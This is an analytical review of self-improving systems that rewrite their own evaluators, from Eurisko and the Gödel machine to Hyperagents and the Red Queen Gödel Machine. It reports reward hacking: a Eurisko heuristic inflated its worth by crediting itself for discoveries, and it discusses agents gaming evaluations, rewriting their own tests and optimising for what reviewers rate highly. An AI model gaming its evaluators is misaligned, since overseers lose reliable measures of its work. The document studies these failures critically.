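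The researchers chose the fitness function, the environments and the possible rewards, and the agent took no part in this selection. Because the rewards in the first experiment could depend only on hunger and thirst, the search could not have discovered a reward for exploring new squares. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) allows a wider choice, since its reward function has adjustable parameters and can depend on everything that has happened in the agent's life. The program adjusts these parameters over many lives but still judges them by the total reward from tasks that somebody else defined.

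### The argument that some designer criterion always remains

These examples suggest a general argument that designers can never hand over the criteria completely:

1. A system that changes a criterion needs some rule for choosing the new one.
2. That rule is itself a criterion, because it keeps some standards and discards others.
3. The system may be able to change the rule too, but only by a further rule, and so on.
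4. The first rule in this chain came from the designers.
5. Some criterion of the designers' therefore always remains.

The first premise isn't true of every change. In Ackley and Littman's simulation, mutation could change an agent's inherited ratings without any rule for choosing the change. If the new ratings helped the agent survive, they spread. It is more plausible that standards can improve only if something favours some changes over others.

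Whether the second premise is true depends on what counts as a criterion. A rule that replaces a scoring formula with one that predicts ratings better is clearly a criterion. Starvation also removes some inherited ratings and leaves others, but nobody compares the ratings with a standard. If starvation counts, so does gravity when it brings down a badly built nest, and the conclusion means little more than that every change has a cause. Otherwise, the chain can begin with something that isn't a criterion.

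A rule can apply to itself, contrary to the third premise's assumption that each rule needs a separate rule above it. A club might let its members change any rule, including this one, by a two-thirds vote. They could then vote by two-thirds to require three-quarters in future, without needing a higher rule. Two standards can also serve as tests for each other, as mazes and solvers do in minimal criterion coevolution.

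The fourth premise is true of most programs in the sense that people write the original code, but the content of a standard can still come from elsewhere. OMNI's designers chose to consult a language model, but they did not write the standard of interestingness it had learned from human writing. For living things, the premise is false. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that nature doesn't define a reward function for organisms, so evolution must have produced their preferences. A chain of standards can therefore begin without a designer, although anyone who builds an artificial world has to choose its rules.

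Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow, because where a standard came from is a separate question from what controls it now. Once the club requires a three-quarters vote, the founders' two-thirds rule explains how the present rule came about but no longer governs any changes. People usually make this distinction when they talk about one another. A musician may have learned her taste from a teacher and later used it to reject the teacher's favourite pieces, and nobody would call her judgement the teacher's.

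| Criterion | Where it came from | What controls it during the run |
|---|---|---|
| POET's score limits of 50 and 300 | The researchers | Fixed code |
| OMNI's judgement of what is interesting | Human writing | A fixed language model and the researchers' instructions to it |
| AURORA's descriptor | The robot's sensor readings | A fixed retraining procedure applied to a changing archive |
| The ratings in Ackley and Littman's agents | Inheritance and mutation | Survival in the simulated world |

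A designer's rule can also control very little even if the program always obeys it. Suppose the tune program may replace its evaluator only with one that gives the same verdict as the current one, good or bad, on at least 95% of a fixed set of 1,000 tunes. Each replacement can reverse a different 50 verdicts, so after 20 replacements the evaluator could give the opposite verdict from the original on all 1,000 tunes.

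If the rule instead compared each new evaluator with the original one, no new evaluator could ever differ from the original on more than 50 verdicts. Both versions are fixed rules that people wrote, and both require 95% agreement. They differ only in which evaluator each new one is compared with, the fifth item on the list. Knowing that a designer wrote the rule therefore tells us very little about how much control the designer still has.

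### One standard that everything else must serve

One response to the regress is to accept a fixed standard and let the system change everything else. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, works roughly this way. As Cao and Yang describe it, the machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements, once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. It measures benefit with a utility function, a formula in its code that scores how well it achieves its purpose.

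Suppose the utility function counts the theorems the machine will prove over the next year. The machine could replace its memory, its search method or its way of looking for rewrites. It could even replace the utility function, but only if it proved that the replacement would lead to more theorems by the end of the year. A switch to composing music would almost certainly fail this test, even if music were a much better use of the machine.

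The Gödel machine can therefore change its methods greatly but its purpose very little. This is an advantage if the designers chose the right utility function. If they chose badly, the machine cannot detect the mistake, because it would have to judge the utility function by that same function. The proof requirement is a further obstacle, since someone would need a formal description of the machine and its surroundings accurate enough to predict the effects of a rewrite.

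### An improver that can edit itself

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call such proof-based approaches impractical in real-world settings. The Darwin Gödel machine, which Zhang had earlier helped develop, replaces proof with testing. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. The agent modifies copies of its own code, and the system tests the copies on programming tasks and archives them as starting points for later changes. An agent that becomes better at programming should also become better at modifying itself, because modifying its own code is a programming task.

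The Darwin Gödel machine has one step that it can't modify, a handwritten procedure that analyses each agent's past results and generates instructions for improving it. A second program could improve this procedure, but then a third would have to improve the second, and so on. Zhang and colleagues avoid this regress by combining the agent that does the task and the agent that makes improvements in a single program, a "hyperagent". The improving agent can edit every part of this program, including itself. Its only initial instruction is to modify any part of the code.

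In each round, the system chooses parents from the archive, lets them produce modified versions of themselves, tests these and stores the ones that run. The researchers fixed the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments. An agent with score $\alpha_i$ and $n_i$ working offspring gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{\text{mid}})}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average of the three best scores. The system then picks parents at random in proportion to their weights. If $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is 0.6, an agent that scores 0.6 and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.1. An agent that scores only 0.4 but has no offspring gets about 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become a parent. In this way the researchers decided how much a fresh line of descent should count against a good score.

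They tested the method on two tasks besides programming. In one, the agent had to predict whether machine-learning conferences had accepted or rejected a paper. In the other, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives the median test scores over five runs.

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
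| The same, with its instructions adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the original improver held fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates the improvement. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer. An existing AI reviewer, a more useful comparison, scored 0.630, which falls within the hyperagents' 95% confidence interval of 0.590 to 0.750. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel machine was not statistically significant on either task, but they matched it without being adapted by hand. On programming, they solved 26.7% of a full benchmark, while the original Darwin Gödel machine, which was designed for programming, solved 30.7%.

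The improver's own changes were fairly sensible. It wrote code to track scores across generations and to store its conclusions. In one note, it recorded that the 55th generation was the most accurate at reviewing papers but rejected too many of them, and it suggested combining that generation's critical reasoning with the better balance of the 64th.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the improver had become better at improving by stopping it from editing itself further, then moving it to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. In 50 rounds, improvers from the earlier runs raised the score from 0.0 to 0.630, while the original improver typically produced no gain. Moving only the improver, without the agent that did the earlier tasks, produced nearly the same gain, 0.620. This is good evidence that the improver had learned something general.

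But the initial zero was again a format failure, so some of what it had learned may have been how to avoid that failure. When the researchers let the improvers keep editing themselves for 200 rounds, those with earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier experience seems to have given the hyperagents a head start, but there is little evidence that it raised their final scores.

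The hyperagents also could not change the evaluator, the tasks, the language model or the number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues kept these fixed for safety, to stop the agents from gaming the evaluation and to make the runs comparable. In preliminary experiments, they let the system change how it selected parents, and they suggest editable evaluation as future work. In their view, every system built in practice has some fixed boundary, such as its hardware or its objective.

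Hyperagents therefore avoid an endless series of improvers, but the regress of criteria concerns what counts as an improvement. The system can't change that, although it can change how it looks for improvements. An improver can safely rewrite itself partly because a test it doesn't control determines whether the new version works better. If it could also rewrite the test, a version of the test that gave every agent full marks would look like a great success.

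Within a task, the hyperagents did write their own criteria. For paper review, they developed checklists and decision rules, which were judged against the conferences' past decisions. In the robot task, they practised writing rewards for walking forward, and then had to write rewards for raising the robot's body as high as possible. Their rewards scored 0.372, compared with 0.348 for a standard reward that directly optimised the height measure. The hyperagents' rewards almost always led the robot to jump, while the hand-adapted system's rewards often left it standing tall. As in the experiment with hunger and thirst, the best reward to learn from differed from the measure used to judge the result.

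### Feedback that may be wrong at every level

The Gödel machine and the hyperagents both rely on a standard that they treat as correct. Abram Demski's 2020 essay *Learning Normativity* assumes that nobody can supply such a standard. People make mistakes when they judge a system's behaviour and when they explain how to interpret their judgements. Demski proposes that a system should be able to learn at every level and treat no level's feedback as final.

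In one of his examples, children learn correct usage from people who make errors, and grammar books describe that usage only approximately. A speaker can still learn to recognise errors in the examples she learned from, or in the books.

In the tune program, the lowest level might be ratings of individual tunes. Suppose listeners rate a series of loud tunes highly, and the program learns to favor loudness. A listener could then explain that she liked the rhythm and had put up with the volume. Her comment is about how to interpret the ratings, so the program should revise what it learned from many earlier tunes. She could also be wrong about her own taste, so the program should allow later evidence to override her comment.

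Demski acknowledges that this leads to an infinite number of levels. People can't give separate feedback on all of them, so he wants the system to apply what it learns at one level to the others. If people often exaggerate when they rate tunes, for instance, they may also exaggerate when they comment on the ratings. The essay is a research agenda that sets out what such a system should do but doesn't show that anyone can build one.

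The regress still leaves designers to supply a starting point, such as how much weight to give one comment relative to a thousand ratings. But the system treats this starting point as a first guess, which people can correct later as long as their corrections still affect the system.

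## Programs that have changed their own evaluators

Programs began to revise their own standards long before language models existed. In 1976, Douglas Lenat built AM, which explored elementary mathematics by making new concepts from existing ones. Its successor, Eurisko, could also change the rules it used to judge those concepts. Recent programs use language models to rewrite evaluators, and most check each new evaluator against evidence the program can't alter.

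### AM and Eurisko

AM worked from a large collection of heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some suggested what to try next, such as looking for examples of a new concept. AM used others to judge its discoveries for usefulness and "interestingness", according to Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. It added the discoveries to its vocabulary and built further concepts from them, but it couldn't add heuristics, so when it reached a new field of mathematics, it still had only the rules Lenat had written for the old ones.

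Lenat's first idea was to let AM study heuristics as one more field. This proved much harder than he had expected, and *EURISKO* explains why. AM stored each concept as a small program in Lisp and made new concepts by altering the code, for example by joining two functions or dropping an argument. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to the code for one useful concept often produced another. For instance, making both inputs to multiplication the same gives squaring.

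AM's success therefore owed a lot to its encoding, as Lenat and Brown explained in 1984. Because of Lisp, a candidate was likely to be worth keeping even before any heuristic scored it, so the heuristics' task was easier than it seemed. Haase wrote in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM's seeming promise "was not borne out", since no generation of automated mathematicians appeared.

Heuristics lack the close relationship to Lisp that mathematical concepts happen to have. When Lenat altered the code of useful heuristics in the same way, the new rules were almost always useless or worse. He therefore designed a language in which a heuristic is a record with dozens of slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. Changing one slot usually left a rule that still made sense. Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* compares a concept in Eurisko to a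 box of such slots. For example, the box for an energy gun, from a war game that Eurisko studied, lists it as both an offensive and a defensive weapon.

Eurisko stored each concept as a record, and one of the record's slots, called Worth, held a number. The set union operation, for example, had a worth of 650. Heuristics were also records with a worth, so other heuristics could inspect them, vary them and create new ones. Eurisko could therefore change the rules that judged its concepts, and the worth of those rules depended on what they had helped to discover.

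One of the heuristics that Eurisko created soon reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat could not at first see why, but then found that whenever another heuristic made a valuable conjecture, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Eurisko used that list to assign credit, and the heuristics could edit it.

Suppose each heuristic credited with a valuable conjecture earns ten points. A heuristic that helps with three conjectures out of 100 earns 30 points, while one that just adds its name to the credits for all 100 earns 1,000. Eurisko would then rate the second heuristic higher, although it had discovered nothing. The heuristics could also edit Eurisko's code, so they could have disabled any ordinary safeguard. Lenat eventually made a small part of the code impossible for them to change.

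This early case has the main features of the later ones. The fault was in how Eurisko measured a heuristic's worth, and it could spread without any heuristic intending it. A person found the fault by looking at what the heuristic did, because its worth value didn't reveal the problem. Lenat responded by making part of the standard fixed again.

Eurisko was much less successful at changing its own control procedure, the loop that chooses a topic, a task and then a heuristic. Lenat had stored this loop in the same kind of record so that the program could improve it, but Eurisko's changes always introduced bugs. The records were useful in other ways, such as letting Eurisko detect that a rule's quick preliminary test took longer than the full test it was meant to avoid.

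### Evolving a measure of interestingness

Lenat wrote the first rules for what was interesting, and Eurisko revised them. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) had a language model write such rules from the start. Their environment, FERMAT, lets a program create definitions, make conjectures and send them to an automatic theorem prover.

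FERMAT has nine rules for making definitions and four for making conjectures. One rule turns "$x$ times $z$ equals $y$" into "there is a $z$ such that $x$ times $z$ equals $y$", which means $x$ divides $y$. The rules can be combined in so many ways that most results are trivial or dull, so FERMAT needs a way to choose which concepts to develop. An interestingness measure $\mathcal I(m,S)$ is a short Python program that takes a concept $m$ and everything found so far, $S$, and returns a score.

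The language model reads some of the better measures and writes new ones. From time to time, a language model also picks out useful pieces of code from the best measures and adds them to a library, from which later measures can borrow. To test a measure, the researchers let it guide FERMAT's choices for a number of steps. They look for the measure

$$\mathcal I^*=\arg\max_{\mathcal I}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_{\mathcal E}(S_t,a_t)\Big],$$

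where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$. The reward $R_{\mathcal E}$ is 1 if the action produces a concept on a list $\mathcal E$ of well-known ones and 0 if it doesn't. The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, can give less credit to later discoveries. A measure therefore survives if it leads FERMAT to concepts that mathematicians already have names for.

The evolved measures helped the search find clearly more of the listed concepts than handwritten measures did, in both elementary number theory and finite field theory. This is good evidence that, when the task is to recover known mathematics, a program can find better measures of interestingness than people have written.

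Gangloff, whose study of what mathematicians single out appears earlier, describes this method as learning interestingness from the program's own exploration, independently of what humans select. The measure's inputs do come from FERMAT's discoveries, but humans chose the list used to decide which measures survive. A measure that led to an important concept nobody had yet named would get no credit for it unless the concept helped FERMAT reach something on the list.

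A surviving measure scores a concept by its properties and history, so it could still give a high score to one that isn't on the list. Measures chosen for rediscovering prime numbers may well be good at spotting similar new concepts, but the reward doesn't test whether they are.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine: how an evaluator gets replaced

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets part of the test change during the search. By contrast, Tsoukalas and colleagues evolved a measure under a fixed test, and Hyperagents, described in the previous section, rewrote everything except their test. "Red Queen" refers to the biologist Leigh Van Valen's hypothesis that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do too.

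Each entry in the archive is a workspace of several programs. One does a task, such as writing a scientific paper, and another evaluates the results, for example by reviewing papers. A third, the meta-agent, edits all the code in the workspace, including its own. At each step, the system either makes an edited copy of a workspace or tests one of its programs on a single task. The system chooses which workspace to edit based on how well the workspace and all its descendants have done, because a workspace's own score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do.

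The search proceeds in epochs. Within each epoch, one frozen evaluator grades the work of every task agent. Meanwhile, the meta-agent produces new versions of the evaluator in the edited workspaces, and the system tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known verdicts. At the end of the epoch, the system switches to the evaluator with the best record on the anchor, or keeps the current one if there is a tie.

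To measure a record with $S$ successes and $F$ failures, the system uses a cautious estimate,

$$BB_\epsilon=\text{Quantile}_\epsilon\big[\text{Beta}(1+S,\,1+F)\big],\qquad \epsilon=0.05.$$

The Beta distribution describes which success rates are plausible given an evaluator's record, and the system takes a value near the bottom of that range. An evaluator that is right on its first five examples gets about 0.61, while one that is right on 18 of 20 gets about 0.73. The second ranks higher despite its lower success rate because there is more evidence for it.

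A new evaluator makes some of the old scores meaningless. Suppose a coding agent has ten results from software tests and ten verdicts from a code reviewer. If another reviewer replaces the first, the system erases the verdicts and keeps the test results. It also keeps the code, so the new reviewer can grade it later if the search returns to that agent. Each epoch is twice as long as the last, which keeps the total work of regrading proportional to the length of the search.

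When Iacob and colleagues switched off erasure, the ranking of the workspaces hardly changed after an evaluator was replaced, and eventually the replacements stopped. The search kept returning to agents that retired evaluators had rated highly.

The rule also provides a limited guarantee. If the system could compare evaluators exactly on the whole anchor, each replacement would score higher there than the evaluator it replaced. If its estimates are off by at most $\eta$, each replacement can lower the score by at most $2\eta$. But on an anchor of $N$ equally weighted examples, a score can only rise in steps of $1/N$, so exact comparison allows at most $N$ replacements. An open-ended search under this rule would therefore need people to keep adding to the anchor, or some further source of pressure.

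### Punishing what the last evaluator accepted

Iacob and colleagues supply further pressure in some of their runs. When an evaluator loses its place, the system collects the papers or pieces of code it had accepted from the task agents. Later evaluators then earn credit for rejecting this collection, called the adversarial pool. Their score becomes

$$Q_P(e)=\tfrac12p_+(e)+\tfrac14p_-(e)+\tfrac14r_P(e),$$

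where $p_+$ is the evaluator's accuracy on good examples in the anchor, $p_-$ is its accuracy on bad ones, and $r_P$ is the share of the pool that it rejects.

| | Good examples right | Bad examples right | Pool rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 90% | 80% | 20% | 0.70 |
| Reviewer B | 70% | 90% | 90% | 0.80 |

In this invented case, reviewer A is more accurate on the anchor, but reviewer B wins because it rejects much more of the pool.

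The pool is meant to contain the mistakes of a displaced evaluator, on the assumption that it was too lenient. But the procedure adds everything the old evaluator accepted, including any good work, without checking whether the acceptances were mistakes. This could be a serious problem in programming. One displaced code reviewer judged 262 patches (proposed changes to code), of which only 37 failed the software tests. It accepted most of the patches that passed and most of those that failed, and about 87% of the patches it accepted were correct. A successor that earned credit for rejecting those accepted patches would mostly have been rewarded for rejecting correct code.

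### What people still decided

The programs wrote most of the evaluators' content. In the mathematics runs, for example, the grader began with an instruction to assign one of four labels and no advice on how to choose. The meta-agent turned this into a marking scheme that first lists the steps a proof needs and then checks whether the text proves them. It also told the grader to be especially strict with solutions that rely on large unproved results. A later edit relaxed the grading of short proofs and proofs that differ from the model solution.

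People chose the anchor and the rule for replacing evaluators, and the system could change neither. The table shows the anchors.

| Task agent | Evaluator | Anchor for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of scientific papers | Paper reviewer | Past decisions to accept or reject papers |
| Writer of olympiad proofs | Proof grader | Grades that people gave to proofs |
| Programmer, on the Polyglot benchmark | Code reviewer | Accepted and rejected code changes from human reviews |
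| Programmer, on the DeepSWE benchmark | Code reviewer | Code from other models that passed or failed the tests |

Of the five things a designer can hand over, the Red Queen Gödel Machine controls the evaluator's content but not the replacement rule or the standard that rule relies on. The researchers also set the weights in $Q_P$, the epoch timing and the minimum evidence needed for a replacement.

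Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, while a good one keeps them accurate but confines them to its judgements. Any improvement beyond the benchmark therefore has to come from something else, such as the pool. They also say that the human decisions and grades in their anchors are imperfect, and the system has no way to correct them. Demski, by contrast, proposed that no level of feedback should be beyond correction.

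In a further experiment, the researchers changed the tasks on a schedule but kept the evaluator fixed. They used the robot task from Hyperagents, in which agents practise on rewards for walking before the test on jumping. During practice, they added an obstacle after 20 evaluations and a larger one after 50. All five searches with this curriculum produced a robot that jumped, compared with three of five without it, and the average score was 0.365 versus 0.306. Changing the tasks seems to have helped here, but the researchers planned every change in advance.

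### Results in programming

The comparison system, which the paper calls HGM-H, combines Hyperagents with a more efficient search method and keeps its evaluators fixed. Both systems used the language model GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software tasks. The Red Queen coder solved 82.1% of the tasks the researchers had held back, and the HGM-H coder solved 75.0%.

Only 28 tasks were held back, so these figures mean 23 solved tasks against 21. Each system also ran only one search, and a lead of two tasks could easily be luck. When both coders were allowed to reason for longer, the lead was again two tasks at a medium setting and one task at a high setting. On Polyglot, the coders solved 119 and 116 of 166 tasks (71.7% and 69.9%), but the Red Queen search used fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to reach its best coder on that benchmark.

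It's also doubtful that the code reviewers' verdicts caused the improvement on DeepSWE. Iacob and colleagues later checked every verdict against the results of the software tests:

| Code reviewers on DeepSWE | Accepted when the code passed | Accepted when the code failed |
|---|---|---|
| The six reviewers before the last | 89% to 100% | 82% to 100% |
| The last reviewer | 35% | 21% |

The six earlier reviewers approved nearly everything, so their verdicts could hardly have helped the search tell good coders from bad ones. The last reviewer was more discerning, but it rejected most of the correct code and took over only after the system had produced its winning coder.

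The reviewer may still have helped in another way. The coder and the reviewer share much of their code, and 83% of the successful code edits in the DeepSWE run affected code that both used. An edit that helped the reviewer read a software project, for example, might also have helped the coder. If so, the second task itself was useful, and the evolving standard mattered less. A run in which the reviewer gave random verdicts would help separate these explanations.

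The reviewers' score on their anchor rose from 0.03 at the start to 0.22 before the winning coder appeared, and to 0.48 by the end. For much of the search, though, a better anchor score didn't mean that the reviewers judged the coder's work usefully. The anchor may have been unusually hard, since the failed code in it had passed 91% of the tests on average.

### Results in writing papers

A software test can show whether code works, but no such test exists for a scientific paper. During the search, only the current epoch's reviewer scored the writer. To compare the final writers, Iacob and colleagues had each one write 100 papers from the titles and abstracts of existing papers, and four reviewing programs judged the results.

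| Reviewing program | Baseline's papers accepted | Red Queen's papers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Sakana's fixed reviewer | 1% | 5% |
| Published Hyperagents reviewer | 12% | 40% |
| The baseline's own reviewer | 64% | 86% |
| The Red Queen's own reviewer | 10% | 31% |
| Average of all four | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Average without the Red Queen's own | 25.7% | 43.7% |

The last row is recalculated from the other figures. The Red Queen's writer leads by a factor of 1.7 when its own reviewer is excluded and 1.86 when it is included, so the result doesn't depend on a system judging itself. The result doesn't depend on the longer search behind that writer either, since another Red Queen writer, from about the same amount of search as the baseline's, had an average acceptance rate of 38.8%.

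A harder problem is that no person judged any of the papers. All four reviewers are programs built on GPT-5.5, the same language model that wrote the papers. Their acceptance rates for the same 100 papers range from 5% to 86%, so the average has no obvious meaning. The Red Queen's writer did better with each reviewer, which is good evidence that it writes papers that do well with reviewers of this kind. The papers could be better, or the writer could have learned what GPT-5.5 tends to rate highly.

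The researchers knew of one form of this problem. The baseline's reviewer accepted machine-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones. Once the pool of previously accepted papers was in use, the Red Queen's search selected a stricter reviewer. This reviewer accepted 32% of the human papers and 29% to 31% of the machine-written papers from the search's own writers. It was 80% accurate on the human papers, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced and 88% for the baseline's.

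Iacob and colleagues call this reviewer equally stringent towards both kinds of paper because it accepts them at about the same rate. But equal rates show equal stringency only if the papers are equally good, which nobody established. If the machine-written papers were much worse, a fair reviewer would accept far fewer of them. The pool can correct a reviewer that is too generous, but it contains no information about when to stop correcting.

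The clearest evidence for replacing evaluators comes from a run with a smaller model in which the reviewer stayed fixed. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's test papers. Its verdicts could no longer distinguish better writers from worse ones, so the search had no basis for selection. A fixed learned evaluator can evidently stop being useful for selection in this way, whatever the merits of the particular replacements.

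### Results in writing proofs

Three programs graded proofs for 20 olympiad problems on a scale of 0 to 7, and one of the programs was again the system's own. The table gives average marks with one standard error, a measure of how much the averages might vary by chance.

| Prover | Average of three graders | Average without the Red Queen's grader | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Queen | 4.33 ± 0.41 | 4.03 | 48.3% |
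| A prover designed by people for olympiad problems | 4.07 ± 0.42 | 4.08 | 55.0% |
| Baseline | 3.73 ± 0.43 | 3.60 | 45.0% |

The error ranges overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that the Red Queen's prover is better than either of the other two provers. Its lead over the human-designed prover disappears without its own grader on the panel. That grader gave full marks to 60% of the prover's solutions, while the other two graders did so for 40% and 45%.

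The uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows, because the researchers calculated the errors from 60 marks that came from three graders marking the same 20 solutions. If a problem suits one prover, all three marks tend to rise together.

The evidence about the grader itself is better, because its test used proofs that people had graded. In a separate experiment on 548 such proofs, the full method's grader matched the human grade exactly 67.3% of the time, compared with 58.8% without the pool and 56.0% without replacements. However, a version in which the grader's code could evolve while the evaluator guiding the search stayed fixed reached 65.7%, and all of these estimates have wide, overlapping margins. Most of the improvement may therefore come from letting a program rewrite its grader, with little extra benefit from letting the new grader guide the search.

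### Other ways to decide which evaluator is better

Some systems that rewrite their evaluators have no human grades to compare them with, so it matters how they decide that a new evaluator is better than the old one.

*Who Grades the Grader?* (2026), by Xing Zhang and colleagues, takes much the same approach as the Red Queen Gödel Machine. According to Iacob and colleagues, it evolves an agent's skills together with the metrics that score them, and finds that checking the metrics against known answers keeps them reliable. The main difference is that the Red Queen system also rewrites the program that makes the improvements.

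Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, make their own examples for testing an evaluator, which they call a verifier. Their system damages a copy of a language model's answer in one respect, for instance by removing something the question asked for or adding an unsupported claim. The original should then be better in that respect, without anyone having to grade either answer, and a good verifier should rank it above the copy.

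Each kind of damage forms a family of examples. If $p_j$ is the share of pairs in family $j$ for which a verifier prefers the original, its score is

$$\tfrac14\min_j\,(2p_j-1).$$

A verifier's score depends only on the family of errors it judges least accurately. Suppose one verifier is right about 95% of omissions, 95% of unsupported claims and 55% of irrelevant additions, and another is right about 80%, 75% and 70%. The first has the better average but scores only 0.025, because it is barely better than guessing on irrelevant additions. The second scores higher, at 0.10. A new verifier must also outperform the current one on pairs that weren't used to choose the new one.

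The verifier finds a weakness in the agent's draft, the agent makes one repair, and the verifier chooses between the two versions. Accepted repairs can also become advice for later tasks, so a bad verifier can affect those tasks too. In an outside evaluation on six open-ended benchmarks, the result beat the model's ordinary answer 59.0% of the time for a small model and 57.2% for a larger one, where 50% would mean no difference. Most of this gain came from making a repair at all, and a smaller part came from letting the verifier evolve.

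This is a clever way to get reliable labels, but it tests only whether a verifier notices damage. A verifier could pass every such test and still fail to recognise an answer that is better in a way nobody has thought of. Xu and colleagues note that success on their pairs will carry over to the agent's real answers only if the damage resembles the faults in those answers. People chose the three general kinds of damage. A language model suggests others after comparing the agent's answers with those of a larger model, so some of the standard comes from the larger model.

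*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach, using a single language model with no contest between evaluators. The model writes a question based on an existing document, answers it up to 32 times, and writes a rubric of at most five criteria for grading the answers. It then applies the rubric and learns to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one.

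The rubric strongly influences what the model learns. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, and an answer gets a score $s_k$ of 0, 1 or 2 on it. The final score is the weighted average $\sum_k w_ks_k/\sum_k w_k$. Suppose one answer gets 2 for accuracy and 0 for style, and another gets 1 for accuracy and 2 for style. If accuracy has a weight of 3 and style a weight of 1, the first answer wins 1.5 to 1.25. If the weights are swapped, the second wins 1.75 to 0.5, and the model learns to favor that kind of answer instead.

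The method discards malformed rubrics and cases where all the answers score the same, but it never compares one rubric with another. The rubrics stay sensible mainly because the model can see the document when it writes them, though it can't when it answers the question. For a medical question, the model can copy the correct answer from the document into the rubric, but for a story, the document is only a general guide to good writing.

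Even so, the trained models improved on outside tests. On a health benchmark with criteria written by human experts, a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 26.7 to 29.6, and a version already trained to follow instructions rose from 40.4 to 41.1. Creative writing scores rose by two to three points. These modest gains show that a model can learn something from rubrics that nobody has checked individually, but not that its rubrics improve during training, and the method doesn't reward it for improving them.

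| System | What it changes | What decides that the new evaluator is better | Where that standard comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | The heuristics that judge concepts and other heuristics | A worth score, which one heuristic managed to inflate | Lenat's rules for giving credit, part of which he later protected |
| Evolved interestingness measures | The program that scores mathematical concepts | How many well-known concepts it leads to | A list that people chose |
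| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The instructions and code of its reviewers and graders | Its record on an anchor, in some runs combined with rejecting what the last evaluator accepted | Human decisions and grades or software tests, under the researchers' rule |
| *Who Grades the Grader?* | The metrics that score an agent's skills | Checks against known answers | An anchor outside the metrics |
| Verifier–harness co-evolution | The verifier's criteria and how it combines them | How often it detects the kind of damage it is worst at detecting | Three kinds of damage named by people, and others suggested by a language model |
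| Self-written rubrics | The rubric, which is new for every question | Nothing, because the method never compares rubrics | No standard for rubrics, though existing documents guide their content |

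## How a self-made criterion can be checked and controlled

When a program replaces its evaluator and its scores then rise, either the work has improved or the new evaluator is more lenient. One way to tell is to run both evaluators on the same old work. Suppose a program's old stories passed 40% of the time under the old evaluator, and its newest stories pass 70% of the time under the new one. If the new evaluator also passes 70% of the old stories, the scores probably rose because the new evaluator is more lenient.

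Strictness doesn't prove quality either, since an evaluator can be strict by rejecting everything, including good work. A better criterion has to separate good work from bad more accurately, and showing this takes evidence from outside the evaluator.

Hyperagents, the system whose agents rewrite their own improvement procedure, started from a published program for grading olympiad proofs and produced a new grader. Zhang and colleagues report that the new grader matched the experts' grades 60.1% of the time on the full benchmark, compared with 56.1% for the original. Among solutions that experts had graded as almost correct, it marked 70 as fully correct, down from 98, and gave 43 the right grade, up from 13. But it recognised fewer of the fully correct solutions, by six percentage points. This is fair evidence of a better standard, although the full benchmark presumably includes problems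 that the search had already used. On the separate test set, the scores were closer, at 70% for the new grader and 67% for the original.

### Cheap estimates, corrected later

In many fields, the real test of a candidate takes months or years, so nobody can check an evaluator against the truth right away. For such cases, *Beyond Fixed Representations* proposes a surrogate verifier, an easily obtained estimate of a candidate's eventual value. If records of earlier attempts exist, a program can learn to predict outcomes from early evidence. Otherwise, Cao and Yang suggest relying on general preferences, such as favouring ideas that shorten the description of the data or predict observations the program hasn't seen. When real outcomes arrive, they should correct the estimate, and override it where the two disagree. Cao and Yang use Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic as an example of what can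 happen when a system optimises the estimate rather than the real outcome.

Recalibration works best when outcomes are known for a fair sample of candidates, but normally only the candidates that the surrogate rated highly are tested. The surrogate can therefore become accurate about those candidates and remain wrong about the rest. Suppose a company has 1,000 possible drugs and tests the 50 that its surrogate ranks highest, and ten of them work. The company learns that the surrogate was wrong about the other 40, but it learns nothing directly about the 950 it didn't test. If 2% of those would have worked, the company has missed 19 drugs, and testing five of the 950 at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding any of them.

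Recalibration also can't help with a new concept if no agreed outcome would settle its value. For such concepts, Cao and Yang want the evaluator to extend itself, for example by writing tests for a new function or designing experiments for a new hypothesis. But a program that writes both a function and its tests can make the same mistake in both. If it overlooks negative numbers when writing the function, it may well leave them out of the tests too.

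### Removing a concept to see what happens

Cao and Yang also suggest removing an invented concept from the system's memory to see whether later performance falls. They prefer this kind of evidence to an observer's impression that something new has appeared, because AM's apparent creativity came partly from its encoding.

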